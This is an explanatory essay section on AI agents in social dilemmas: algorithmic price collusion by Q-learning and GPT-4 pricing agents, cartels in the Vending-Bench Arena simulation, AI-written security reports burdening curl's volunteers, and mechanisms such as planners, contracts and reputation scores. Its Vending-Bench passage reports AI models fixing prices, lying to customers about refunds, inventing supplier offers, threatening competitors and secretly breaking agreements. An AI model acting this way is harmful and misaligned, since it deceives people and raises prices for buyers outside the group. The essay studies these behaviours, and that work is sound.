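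Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. In the main setting, profits were 85 per cent of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, three sellers rarely colluded and four almost never did, although later experiments had more mixed results.

The weak point is that, at a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. A shop that changed its price every minute would take about 19 months to go through that many.

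### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which gave researchers a real market to study. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined how the software affected the stations' profit margins. No record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread.

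A station might also buy such software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station had adopted, since headquarters are less likely to base the decision on conditions in one town.

Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the paper.

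This pattern is what we would expect if the software made the stations compete less. Better demand forecasting alone does not explain it, because that should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that adopted the software when their competitors had not.

It is less clear that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, because the researchers could see prices but not the rules that produced them. A program that instantly matched every cut would have a similar effect without learning anything, since neither station could win customers by cutting first. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude only that the software "may have softened competition".

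### Language models that fear a price war

Language models do not need the long training period, because they can already follow an instruction to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent set prices for one firm over 300 periods. Its input included the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It had no information that its competitor was a machine, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

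The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, then added one of two endings. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profit. In the second, they encouraged it to take risks to gather information and noted that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. They ran the market 21 times with each ending.

Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both endings, but with the first, prices were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Legally unobjectionable wording had therefore changed how much buyers paid. The agents that did not get the hint about lower prices agreed with the fact behind it when asked, so they were not missing that information.

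To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. They found 239, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of those 221 came from agents with the first ending. The researchers then restarted the simulation from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more.

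This shows that worrying about a price war can raise prices, but probably not that it explains most of the effect, since fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases, and this effect faded over several periods. The pattern looks like reward and punishment, but it is weaker evidence than the response to a forced price cut would be, because the agents chose these prices themselves.

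Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, set to reason at length. The results also held when demand varied at random, when the firms were unequal and when they used different kinds of pricing agent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices. They divided the market between them, again without instructions to do so.

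Fish and colleagues picked GPT-4 because it set prices best when it was the only seller. This was a sensible test of a single agent, but it did not show what two such agents would do together. Each agent also did what its principal wanted by raising profits.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

The agents in those experiments could not talk to each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, answer customers and deal with one another, so they can agree on prices openly.

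Several of Anthropic's Claude models fixed prices in a business simulation run by Andon Labs. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. According to test results quoted by Inc., it also deceived competitors, took advantage of one that was desperate, and lied to customers about refunds. The table summarises what Andon Labs found in this and related simulations.

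| Claude model | Price-fixing | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Lied about paying refunds; used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None of the above |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Lied to a supplier about a rival offer; planned to make a competitor dependent on it |
| Opus 5 | Made agreements, then secretly undercut them | Invented supplier offers, ignored complaints and put threats in business emails |

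Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a version of the test in which each model runs its business without rival models.

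The change had a downside, as Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and got worse deals from other agents. Each model began the year with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended it with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At high effort, a lower setting, they ended with $5,787 and $7,971 respectively. The training probably does not account for the whole difference at the highest setting, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens there and so had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

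Anderson's report that the misconduct disappeared is true of the lies about refunds and the pressure on competitors, but not of the cartels. Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 fix prices and divide up markets, and in at least one case it showed that it knew what it was doing. Price-fixing therefore seems to depend less on that training than the other misconduct does. The GPT-4 agents are further evidence of this, since they kept prices high with no special business training from the researchers.

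Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other parts of their training, so Anthropic's comparison can't isolate the effect of this one. Some of the behaviour returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

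The instructions may have encouraged this behavior. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. No real person lost money, and a model may treat a simulated competitor as an opponent in a game. But misconduct was not necessary for success. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena and refunded every customer, although it too joined price cartels.

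Some of the dishonesty helped buyers. In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to accept a minimum price and then undercut them. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and won with a record $11,182. In the example with two sellers, buyers get 2 points when both sellers keep a price-fixing agreement and 5 when one breaks it.

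Training an agent to keep every promise to other agents would therefore make it a more reliable member of a cartel. Buyers need an agent that refuses to make price-fixing agreements. The lies to suppliers and customers are a separate problem because they directly harm people outside the group of sellers.

Agents also cooperate against outsiders in settings other than markets. In a 2026 security test described by Anderson, agents coordinated on misconduct and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

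### Is learned collusion common outside simulations?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI sellers would learn to fix prices in real markets. Q-learning takes a long time and costs money while it learns, and a competitor may be able to exploit it. Real markets also change more than simulated ones. When Calvano and colleagues had an extra seller enter and leave at random, profits fell to less than 60 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and cutting prices paid off in a sizeable fraction of cases.

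Some apparent collusion may also be a mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones did. Such programs cannot punish one another, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. A company would soon replace software that earned less than it could.

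Fish and colleagues point out that language models weaken the argument about training time. A GPT-4 agent reached high prices within 300 periods, rather than hundreds of thousands. Companies are also letting software set more of their prices. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of 1,600 popular items on Amazon had automated their prices, according to research cited by Calvano and colleagues. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

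A 2026 study by Adams and colleagues found that markups grew faster at companies that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that estimates more precisely what each customer will pay. Growing companies may also be more likely to buy the software.

No study has yet linked higher margins in a real market to programs that punish price cuts. The simulations show how programs carry out this punishment, while the petrol data show higher margins in a real market but not what the programs were doing. Companies rarely reveal how their pricing software works, so the lack of proven cases is little evidence that collusion is rare. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is "still difficult to assess". The petrol study and the experiments with language models have since added evidence of the risk, but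 they have not shown how common such collusion is.

### Pricing without an agreement

Liability under competition law mostly depends on whether there was an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two shops that keep their prices high just by watching each other have not made an agreement, and it is hard to say what a court should order them to do instead, since no business can ignore what its competitors charge.

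The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena would be easier to deal with, because those agents proposed prices to one another and accepted them. A company whose agent did this would probably struggle to argue that it had made no agreement. The programs of Calvano and colleagues and the GPT-4 agents are much harder, because they exchanged only public prices.

California has gone further than most places with a law that, since January 2026, has specifically covered pricing algorithms that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. But it applies only when businesses use such an algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy, or when one business coerces another into adopting the recommended price. Two sellers that happened to use the same model without agreeing on anything would probably fall outside it.

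In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's competition division, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In his view, a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This pressures companies to examine their agents, but it does not make high prices illegal when the agents learned them independently. In August 2026, Fish and colleagues still described regulation of such agents as a matter for the future.

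Rules about what instructions companies can give their pricing agents would not achieve much, because the GPT-4 agents were not told to collude, and the wording that raised prices most only repeated a goal that every business has. A regulator could instead run a company's agent in a simulated market with other sellers' agents, force one to cut its price, and check whether the rest punish it. The result would depend on which agents took part, so passing the test once would not clear an agent for every market.

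Asking companies to publish how their agents set prices could backfire, because competitors would read it too. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advised clients in 2023 not to reveal anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, since regulators might treat such disclosures as communicating with competitors. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid that problem. Marketplaces can also act without new laws. Fish and colleagues point to work by Johnson and colleagues (2023) on platform rules that reduce the harm to buyers when sellers' programs learn to keep prices high.

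## AI-written submissions and the time of volunteers

Volunteers maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and help to improve. They lose time when strangers send them reports that take almost no effort to write. Their attention is a shared resource, like the apples in Harvest.

The curl project has kept an unusually full public record of what happens when it becomes easy to take up volunteers' time. Its software transfers data over the internet and runs in perhaps 30 billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and works on it full-time, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report of a security flaw occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week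 for curl, so a single false report could use up all of that time.

### Why a loyal agent would send a bad report

Suppose, using invented figures, that a report has a 2 per cent chance of describing a real flaw. Knowing about the flaw is worth $500 to the project, which pays the sender a reward of that amount. The report costs $1 to send and takes $30 of a volunteer's time to check.

The sender expects to gain 0.02 × $500 − $1 = $9. The project pays the reward in return for something of equal value, so it breaks even, but the volunteers lose time worth $30. The total therefore changes by $9 − $30 = −$21. An agent that serves its user well will send the report. If a hundred agents each send one, their users can expect to gain a total of $900, while the volunteers lose time worth $3,000.

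With these numbers, sending a report pays if the chance of a real flaw is above 0.2 per cent, but it raises the total only if the chance is above 6.2 per cent. Reports between these thresholds benefit the sender but lower the total. Before AI, writing a credible report took real effort. If that effort had cost $200, the thresholds would have been 40 and 46 per cent. The harmful range would have been just as wide, but few people could produce reports that fell into it, whereas almost anyone with a chatbot can now produce a report with a 2 per cent chance.

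Senders can lose in the end too. If the maintainers respond by ending the rewards, careful researchers lose them along with everyone else.

### How the reports reached curl

Stenberg reported an early case from 2023, in which someone asked the chatbot Bard to find a flaw in curl and submitted what it made up. In May 2025, curl received a more convincing report about its handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, that the function named in the report did not exist and the debugging session was fake.

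That month, Willison (2025) quoted Stenberg as saying that the team had still not seen one valid report made with AI help. Stenberg published yearly counts in his weekly email of 28 November 2025. The later figures in the table come from his emails of 27 February and 8 August 2026 and from *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). "Slop" is his word for AI-written reports that look plausible but are worthless.

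| Period | Reports | Confirmed as real flaws | Identified as slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | almost 13% | 6 |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | below 6% | 28 |
| February 2026, just after rewards ended | 8 | 1 report | not reported |
| Spring 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | no longer a problem |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 report | not reported |

Between 2024 and late 2025, the number of reports rose by 54, while the number of confirmed flaws fell from about 11 to about 8. Even if each report took only 1.5 hours to check, the team spent at least 25 hours of checking per confirmed flaw, up from about 12 in 2024.

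Identified slop accounts for only 22 of the 54 extra reports. Even excluding these reports, the confirmed share would have fallen by almost half. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but he says slop is hard to identify, so the number of AI-written reports in 2025 is unknown.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By mid-2025, it had paid a little over $90,000 for reports of 81 real flaws, and Stenberg had considered the rewards a success. But a single report could earn from $500 to $10,000, and he thought the hope of a large payment was attracting the slop.

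Later events do not settle whether he was right. Only eight reports arrived in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, where developers share code. New reports arrived as soon as it moved back to HackerOne. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid rewards said its reports had increased by 600 per cent.

The quality then improved sharply in March. Asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

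### Chatbots or autonomous agents?

Stenberg mostly describes people who asked a chatbot to find a flaw and forwarded its answer. When the team asked questions, the sender often pasted back the chatbot's apologies, so the volunteers were in effect talking to the chatbot. Many senders seem to have believed they were helping. Stenberg blames people for the slop, not software acting by itself.

In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which says it uses an AI agent to search for unknown flaws, reported a flaw that curl confirmed. Of the reports sent to curl, this is the clearest candidate for the work of an autonomous agent. Stenberg calls it the first report in which AI seemed to have found a real flaw in curl. He does not know how much of the work people did, and the exchange felt very human to him.

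Outside curl, a report sent to a security mailing list in July 2026 had a label naming OpenClaw, a system for running autonomous agents, as the sender. One participant asked whether the label ruled out human review. Schwartz (2026), another participant, then argued that people who use OpenClaw take no part at any stage, though this was one person's opinion.

The slop is therefore weak evidence about obedient agents. A chatbot that invents a function fails its user as well as the maintainers, because a false report earns nothing. An ordinary test for made-up answers could expose that fault. The sender in the worked example has a different problem, because the agent could report the 2 per cent chance honestly and still do harm. Curl's experience after the tools improved is more relevant to that problem.

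### Better reports, more work

AI tools were already useful to curl while the slop was at its worst. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. The team made about 50 fixes from that first list. One bug reported that autumn had gone unnoticed for over a decade. As of 13 December 2025, curl was preparing to announce three flaws, all found by AI tools, although two of that week's six reports were slop.

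In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg credits three AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published security flaws. He considers such tools much better at finding flaws than any earlier kind of code analyser.

People still have to check what the tools find. A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" security flaws, but after several hours the team agreed with only one, which was of low severity. The scan also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms. In June 2026, a security engineer working with OpenAI reported 22 issues, and the team initially treated one of them as a confirmed security flaw.

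Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The reports were accurate but long. He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. Halfway through a release cycle, the team had confirmed 12 flaws, a record.

In the worked example, raising the chance of a real flaw from 2 to 16 per cent changes the total from a loss of $21 per report to a gain of $49. But that assumes checking still costs $30. Once a team has no spare hours, checking another report takes time from sleep, new features or work on a more serious flaw. If that time is worth more than $79, a report with a 16 per cent chance of a real flaw lowers the total.

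At this stage, the tools were doing what their users wanted, and the users were right to send what they found, but the volunteer maintainers were still overwhelmed. Many senders, each with a good reason to act, together caused this harm, though most of them were people using AI and not agents acting alone. The harm to maintainers may also be smaller than the benefit to everyone who runs safer software.

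Nobody has measured the total effect. Almost all the flaws found in recent years were of low or medium severity, and many might never have hurt anyone. But Stenberg announced 22 security fixes for the October 2026 release, one of them for curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. In the worked example, a report with a 2 per cent chance of describing a real flaw breaks even if a real flaw is worth $1,550, and a serious flaw in software this common could be worth far more. Attackers can use the same tools, so an unreported flaw is more dangerous than it used to be. But time spent on reports is time not spent on improving the software, and no one has counted the improvements that maintainers never had time to make.

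It is also unclear how typical curl is. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who had seen the trend were probably more likely to answer.

Automated traffic puts a similar load on web servers. According to Brockmeier, curl's website carries about 75 terabytes of traffic a month, most of it from bots. This does not hurt the project because a sponsor supplies a network of servers to absorb it, but projects without a sponsor can struggle. More servers can solve a bandwidth problem, but adding people to curl's security team is slower because they first have to understand 176,000 lines of code.

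### What the remedies cost honest contributors

Stenberg told his audience that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to report anything. The remedies differ in who bears that cost.

| Remedy | Experience at curl | Cost to an honest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the sender used AI | Senders admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped | Truthful answers bring extra questions |
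| Bans and lower reputation scores | Senders can open new accounts | Small, unless the team misjudges a report |
| Ending rewards | Fewer reports for a month, then more than ever | Loss of $500 to $10,000 for a real flaw |
| Refundable fee | Considered in 2025 | Payment in advance, and its loss if the team rejects the report |
| Minimum account age and limits on reports | On a list of wanted features in February 2026 | Delay for newcomers, even with an urgent flaw |
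| Closing to all reports | Done for July 2026 | No official way to report a flaw for up to a month |

A fee acts most directly on the sender's incentive. In the worked example, a $10 fee that the project returns for real flaws would cost the sender $9.80 on average, turning the expected gain of $9 into a loss of 80 cents. A careful researcher who is right half the time would lose $5 in fees on average but still expect to gain $244. However, curl no longer pays the rewards that would offset that researcher's fees. Stenberg also thought a fee seemed hostile in a project meant to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one.

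Screening reporters by reputation burdens newcomers far more than established researchers. The curl team had no contact with Rogers before his first report in September 2025, so a rule that admitted only known reporters would have turned away one of the project's most useful contributors that year. Stenberg still expects that projects will need to share more information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere.

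Identity checks would make bans harder to escape, because a banned sender could not open another account. But they would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone who finds a flaw at work and fears trouble with an employer. They also would not stop a well-meaning person from sending a bad report under their own name.

Pausing the intake of reports gave the maintainers the most relief. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the July break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team went back to reviewing proposed features and took time off. He knew of no serious incident, but said it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained from the pause. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. He had feared a flood of reports on reopening, but it did not come. People may have lost interest, reported elsewhere or had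 less to report.

The curl project has since found a way to spread the work without excluding anyone. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, preferably with a proposed fix. More people can then help check the reports, although attackers can read them too. In *A gold ceremony to remember*, Stenberg adds that the team is gradually raising the threshold for a low-severity flaw, so the most far-fetched cases no longer qualify.

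Paying more developers would put no burden on honest reporters. In May, Stenberg asked companies that use curl in their products to help fund it. In July, the project stopped accepting reports but continued to support paying customers, and no new companies signed up. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been free-riding, since a fix paid for by one company protects all the others.

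## A planner that pays learning agents to cooperate

A refundable fee at curl would have made weak reports unprofitable without anyone persuading the senders. This is an example of what economists call mechanism design, which means changing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) applied the idea to learning agents by adding a planning agent that watches the players of a social dilemma and gives them extra rewards or punishments. The planner also learns, and it aims to maximise the players' total payoff, not counting the rewards and punishments it gives.

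### How a payment changes what agents learn

A simple learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma drifts towards defection because its expected payoff, 1 − *p* + 3*q*, falls by 1 point for each unit of *p*, its own chance of cooperating. Suppose a planner pays it 1.5 points whenever it cooperates. The expected payment is 1.5*p*, so the payoff becomes:

1 − *p* + 3*q* + 1.5*p* = 1 + 0.5*p* + 3*q*

The slope is now −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and the same learner drifts towards cooperation. Against a cooperator, it gets 4.5 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Greed and fear are both −0.5, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

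Anyone who knew the payoffs could set this payment by hand. A planner that has to discover it faces a difficulty, because its payments do not count towards the total it is trying to raise. They affect that total only by changing what the players learn, and so how they play later. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. It predicts how each player is about to change and adjusts its payments to raise the total payoff after that change:

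Δ*θ*<sub>plan</sub> = *η*<sub>plan</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *η*<sub>i</sub> (∇<sub>plan</sub>∇<sub>i</sub>*V*<sub>i</sub><sup>pay</sup>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>i</sub>*V*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ*θ*<sub>plan</sub> | The change in the numbers that determine the planner's payments |
| *η*<sub>plan</sub>, *η*<sub>i</sub> | How far the planner and player *i* move in one learning step |
| *V*<sub>i</sub><sup>pay</sup> | The payments that player *i* can expect from the planner |
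| ∇<sub>i</sub>*V*<sub>i</sub><sup>pay</sup> | How those payments change as player *i* changes its behaviour, which is the push they give to its learning |
| ∇<sub>plan</sub> | How that push changes as the planner adjusts its numbers |
| ∇<sub>i</sub>*V* | How the players' total payoff changes as player *i* changes its behaviour |
| Σ<sub>i</sub> and <sup>T</sup> | Add up the results for all players, multiplying matching entries where a player has several adjustable numbers |

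The formula comes from an approximation. If the players' steps are small, the total payoff after the next step is roughly the present total plus the sum of each player's step multiplied by ∇<sub>i</sub>*V*. Part of each step comes from the game itself, which the planner cannot change, so the rule includes only the part that comes from the payments.

In the simplest case, the planner adjusts only *m*, the payment for cooperating. A player who cooperates with probability *p* expects a payment of *m* × *p*, so raising *m* by 1 raises the push on its learning by 1. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the total payoff is 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*, which grows by 2 for each unit of either player's cooperation. If the players' step size is 0.05 and the planner's is 1, *m* rises by 2 × 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 at every step. Two players who start with a cooperation probability of 0.25 first become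 less cooperative, because the payment is still too small. Their probability reaches its lowest point, 0.10, when *m* reaches 1. After 11 steps it is back at 0.25 and still rising.

Nothing in the rule so far stops *m* from growing. Baumann and colleagues therefore capped payments at 3 points and lowered the planner's score slightly as its payments grew. This deduction affects whether the planner uses rewards or fines. Fining a player 1.5 points for defecting gives the same slope of +0.5 as paying 1.5 for cooperating, but the average amount depends on how often players cooperate. When they cooperate a quarter of the time, rewards average 0.375 points and fines 1.125. When they cooperate 95 per cent of the time, rewards average 1.425 and fines 0.075. In the experiments, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. Its payments then shrank towards zero as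 defection became rare.

### Switching the planner off

Baumann's thesis reports ten training runs for each of three games. The players began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds, with or without the planner. Baumann then switched the planner off for another 4,000 rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the standard payoffs. In his version of Chicken, the payoffs were 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. In his Stag Hunt, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was 2, and the others matched the Prisoner's Dilemma.

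| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Total payoff without the planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Total payoff with the planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Total payoff after switch-off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

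The planner brought about cooperation in all three games, but cooperation lasted without the planner only where mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope returns to −1 as soon as the payments stop, so the players learn to defect again. In this Stag Hunt, the slope is 2*q* − 1, which is positive whenever the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Once the planner has raised both players' probability of cooperating above one half, their own rewards are enough for them to keep learning to cooperate.

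In Chicken, the slope is 1 − 1.5*q*. When both players almost always cooperate, each gains by defecting a little more. Once one of them defects often, the other does better by cooperating. The 53.8 per cent is an average over runs that varied widely, and it was probably still falling when measured. This matters little for the players' combined payoff, because one defector and one cooperator together earn 5.5 points in this version of the game, close to the maximum of 6.

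These results assume that the planner knew the players' exact expected payoffs and had access to the internal parameters that controlled their choices. When it had to estimate those payoffs from the rounds it observed, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, while its average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points a round. Cooperation fell to 52.2 per cent in Chicken but only to 96.0 per cent in the Stag Hunt, where imperfect incentives can be enough. Agents may also have reasons to hide how they work. Baumann suggests inferring their strategies from their moves, but leaves this for later experiments.

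The planner does not necessarily need money of its own. It can take 1.5 points from a player who defects on a cooperator and give them to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 points and defecting earns 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1. The slope is again +0.5, and the planner transfers nothing when both players cooperate. A planner restricted to such transfers reached 91.4 per cent mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98.9 per cent in Chicken. In the Stag Hunt it averaged 69.2 per cent, with a spread consistent with seven successful runs and three failures.

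Baumann also tested the planner on a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, where each cooperator gave up 1 point to give each of the other nine a third of a point. The planner again brought the group to a high level of cooperation.

The planner did much worse in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero. With the planner, their combined score rose above zero, but the amount varied widely across the five training runs, and learning took more than 100,000 games. In one run, one of the agents finished well below zero. Baumann calls the results mixed. They are the only results in the thesis from a game in which cooperation requires a series of actions rather than a single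 choice.

### Four mechanisms for language models

Language models can read the rules of a mechanism, so they do not need thousands of rounds to respond to its incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four mechanisms on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Trust game, a three-player public-goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Every model played with every other and was instructed to maximise its own points.

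With no mechanism, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. This included models that answered without reasoning first, which weakens the idea from the public-goods experiments that reasoning itself causes defection. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | All six models equally common | After selection |
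|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again with an 80% chance | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, basic | New partners each round, who can see a player's recent record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, extended | The same, plus the records of past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Mediation | A third party that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on what each player does | 80% | almost 100% |

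Contracts work like the planner's transfers. If two players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that cooperator 1.5 points, each does best by cooperating.

A mediator can achieve the same without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 3 points and defecting directly earns 1. If the partner chooses a move directly, delegating earns the same as defecting, so delegating is never the worse choice.

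Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players. Mechanisms that depend on future rounds need another round to be likely enough, and the strongest form of the result for reputation needs the extended records. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what real agents will do. In practice, reputation did poorly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, and seeing more of the past reduced cooperation further. Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect of long memories.

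The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. The more cooperative models died out when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it was the models that could not manage cooperation that died out. This partly answers the worry that competition will favour selfish agents, but the simulation only changed how common six existing models were and did not train any of them to exploit the mechanism.

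Contracts also did far better here than in the high-stakes stories of Cobben and colleagues, where they raised success by only 3 percentage points. This is possibly because Tewolde and colleagues had the models propose contracts, vote on them and then play under the winning contract, so one well-designed proposal could serve everyone. But the models gained unequally. On the scale in the table, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent.

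### Agents that report one another

A planner that fines defectors has to know who defected. When nobody can watch everything, the participants may have to report one another, and they can lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. The agents could report rivals for breaking the rules. In the first version, a single report removed the agent it named.

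Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents still filed many false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Removing any competitor helps a marketer. In the fishery, where agents share a lake and gain most by removing those that overfish, their reports were mostly accurate.

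A program that checks reports before acting on them helps, but costs nothing to a liar who can try again. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted. With *v* valid and *f* false reports, the basic score is:

(2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*)

A newcomer scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. An agent with ten valid and five false reports gets the same score (12 ÷ 18), so it can hide regular lies among true reports. The better version makes each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the five lies count as 45 and the score falls to 12 ÷ 58, or 0.21.

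This escalating version was the best or second best of five mechanisms in 11 of 12 settings. Simply expelling any agent whose report failed the check did better in several settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also make mistakes. The simulations divided agents into good and bad, and no agent attacked the checking program, so a determined opponent could probably do more damage.

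### Institutions with fines and a way back

Other researchers want a permanent institution to handle enforcement. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that developers cannot guarantee the behaviour of a group by training its members, because agents that each pass a safety test can still collude. They propose public rules, monitoring, rewards and sanctions that make compliance an agent's best choice, whatever its private goals.

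A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, tested this on two simulated firms that could divide two markets between them, as in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. The institution monitored public market data and moved offenders from a warning to a fine and then to suspension, but they could regain good standing. For sanctions to deter a firm that cares only about profit, the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size must be at least the gain from colluding. If colluding raises a firm's payoff from 1 to 3 and the institution catches the firm a quarter of the time, the sanction must take away at least 8 points.

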